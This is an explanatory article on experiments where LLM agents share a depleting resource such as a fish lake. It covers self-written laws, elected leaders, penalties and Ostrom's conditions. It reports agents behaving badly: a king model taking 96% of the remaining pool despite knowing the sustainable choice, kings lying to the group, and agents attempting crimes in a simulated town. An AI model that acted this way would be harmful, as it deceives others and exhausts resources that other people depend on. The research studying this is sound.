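Piatti and colleagues blamed the failures in GovSim on the models' inability to foresee the effects of their actions. Borah found that understanding those effects wasn't enough to prevent collapse. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet as king it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Another model, o4-mini, could always tell when a king's announcement was false, but its groups still collapsed in every run with a lying king. The weaker agents had no way to stop the king.

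### Laws that agents write themselves

In half of Rehm's main runs, the agents could try to stop each other by proposing laws, written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that won a majority applied automatically in every later round. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, in three environments.

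| Lake's sustainable catch, with a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5, after an early surplus | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Success means the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, although it may have expelled someone. The gain in the first row is promising but could be luck, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. In the second row, the lake supplied just enough fish over the whole game, but only if the group saved some early. The energy agents had coped well with exactly enough energy, but their supply was steady and they didn't have to plan ahead.

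In the third environment, five agents who share the 28 units equally get 5.6 each and all starve, while four agents can live on 7 each. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but when the ballot showed who would go, they passed only 1.6% of expulsion laws across the three environments. If the agents served real principals, expulsion would mean cutting off somebody's service, so this reluctance isn't obviously a fault.

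Shared savings helped more than the power to expel. When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, success rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in nearly all of those successes. The shortfall was at most 7 units a round, so 100 units could have covered it for the whole game. Most groups still failed, which suggests that they managed the fish or the treasury badly. Letting the agents reason for longer also raised success to 27.5%. Letting one agent pass laws on its own raised it to only 15%, and that increase may have been due to chance.

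### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully, some for centuries. Her 1990 book *Governing the Commons* identifies eight features that such systems tend to share. Four are most relevant to these experiments.

| Condition | Did the experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Partly, through GovSim's selfish newcomer and Rehm's expulsions |
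| Monitoring of what each user takes | Not separately |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No |
| A say in the rules for those who must follow them | Yes, in Rehm's experiment and one with elections |

GovSim made each agent's catch public, while the energy experiment kept requests secret. Neither compared the same group with and without monitoring, so they don't show how much monitoring helps.

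*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with elections. Candidates proposed policies for the pool and the other agents voted. Elected leadership increased the groups' survival time by 129%. Unlike Borah's kings, these leaders could only persuade. They also received the true figures for everyone's catch and reported on them, so the benefit may have come partly from monitoring.

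The biggest gap in the evidence is on penalties. A well-chosen penalty could leave an agent that overfishes worse off without reducing the others' catch. In the lake example, if the agent that took 15 tons has to skip the next month's fishing, the other four can keep taking 10 tons each and the lake returns to 100 tons. The offender gets 15 tons over two months instead of 20.

A penalty may not deter an AI agent. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found in a simulated town that punishment didn't change the main offender's behaviour. Blocking crimes before they took effect worked better because it didn't depend on deterrence. Agents still attempted crimes, but the software blocked 341 of them. However, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had designed the system they tested. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes penalties that run from warnings through rate limits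 and suspension to bans. An agent that doesn't remember earlier sessions can't learn from a warning, but a rate limit still contains the damage. Agents can also punish too much. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gemini agents with the option of costly punishment used it so often that they lost resources.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends quotas or rationing, along with automatic cut-offs when total use gets too high. It proposes keeping the cut-off points secret so that agents can't exploit them. This is a sensible defence, but users can't have much say in cut-off points they don't know.

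### Agents with real users

Most of these experiments had no principals. The agents were usually copies of one model with the same instructions, and nobody would have suffered if the reserve had run out. Willis and colleagues came closest to including users. They simulated 512 people who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the common good, then tended to copy people whose agents had earned more. Outcomes in their common-pool game scored 91 out of 100 with groups of four agents and 15 with groups of 64. The share of simulated users who chose the common good settled at 56% with small groups and 19% with large ones. This supports a warning by Reid and colleagues that voluntary restraint fails because less restrained competitors take what the others leave. The simulation left out the habits and loyalties that real users have.

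The results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In one of Rehm's tests, agents facing a severe shortage voted on a law that would remove them from the group. When the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community, 91% voted for the law, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest. None of these figures should therefore be read as a fixed trait of a model. But deployed agents also get short instructions, and "keep my service running" is a plausible one. The energy experiment is a fair warning of what could happen if every user gave that instruction and nobody mentioned the shared supply.

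*In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that a language model told it is in a "public goods game" has probably seen such games in its training data. An agent might then restrain itself in a simulated fishery because it recognises the problem and knows the expected lesson, but miss the same problem in a company's cloud account. Many of the agents also ran on small, cheap models, and stronger ones might plan better. That may not prevent overuse, since some of Borah's kings understood the sustainable choice and emptied the pool anyway.

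The simulated pools also differ from computing power in how they recover. If agents use up a day's allowance of computing by noon, everyone's work stops until the full allowance returns the next morning, but a lake that loses all its fish stays empty. The simulations are therefore a better model of groundwater or fish stocks than of computing power.

Computing power also usually has an operator. A cloud company can give each customer a quota and enforce it automatically, but none of the energy agents could impose quotas on the others. The Earth's capacity to shed waste heat has no operator. If AI systems in many countries drew on it, each government could limit the reactors on its own territory, but none could set a quota for other countries.
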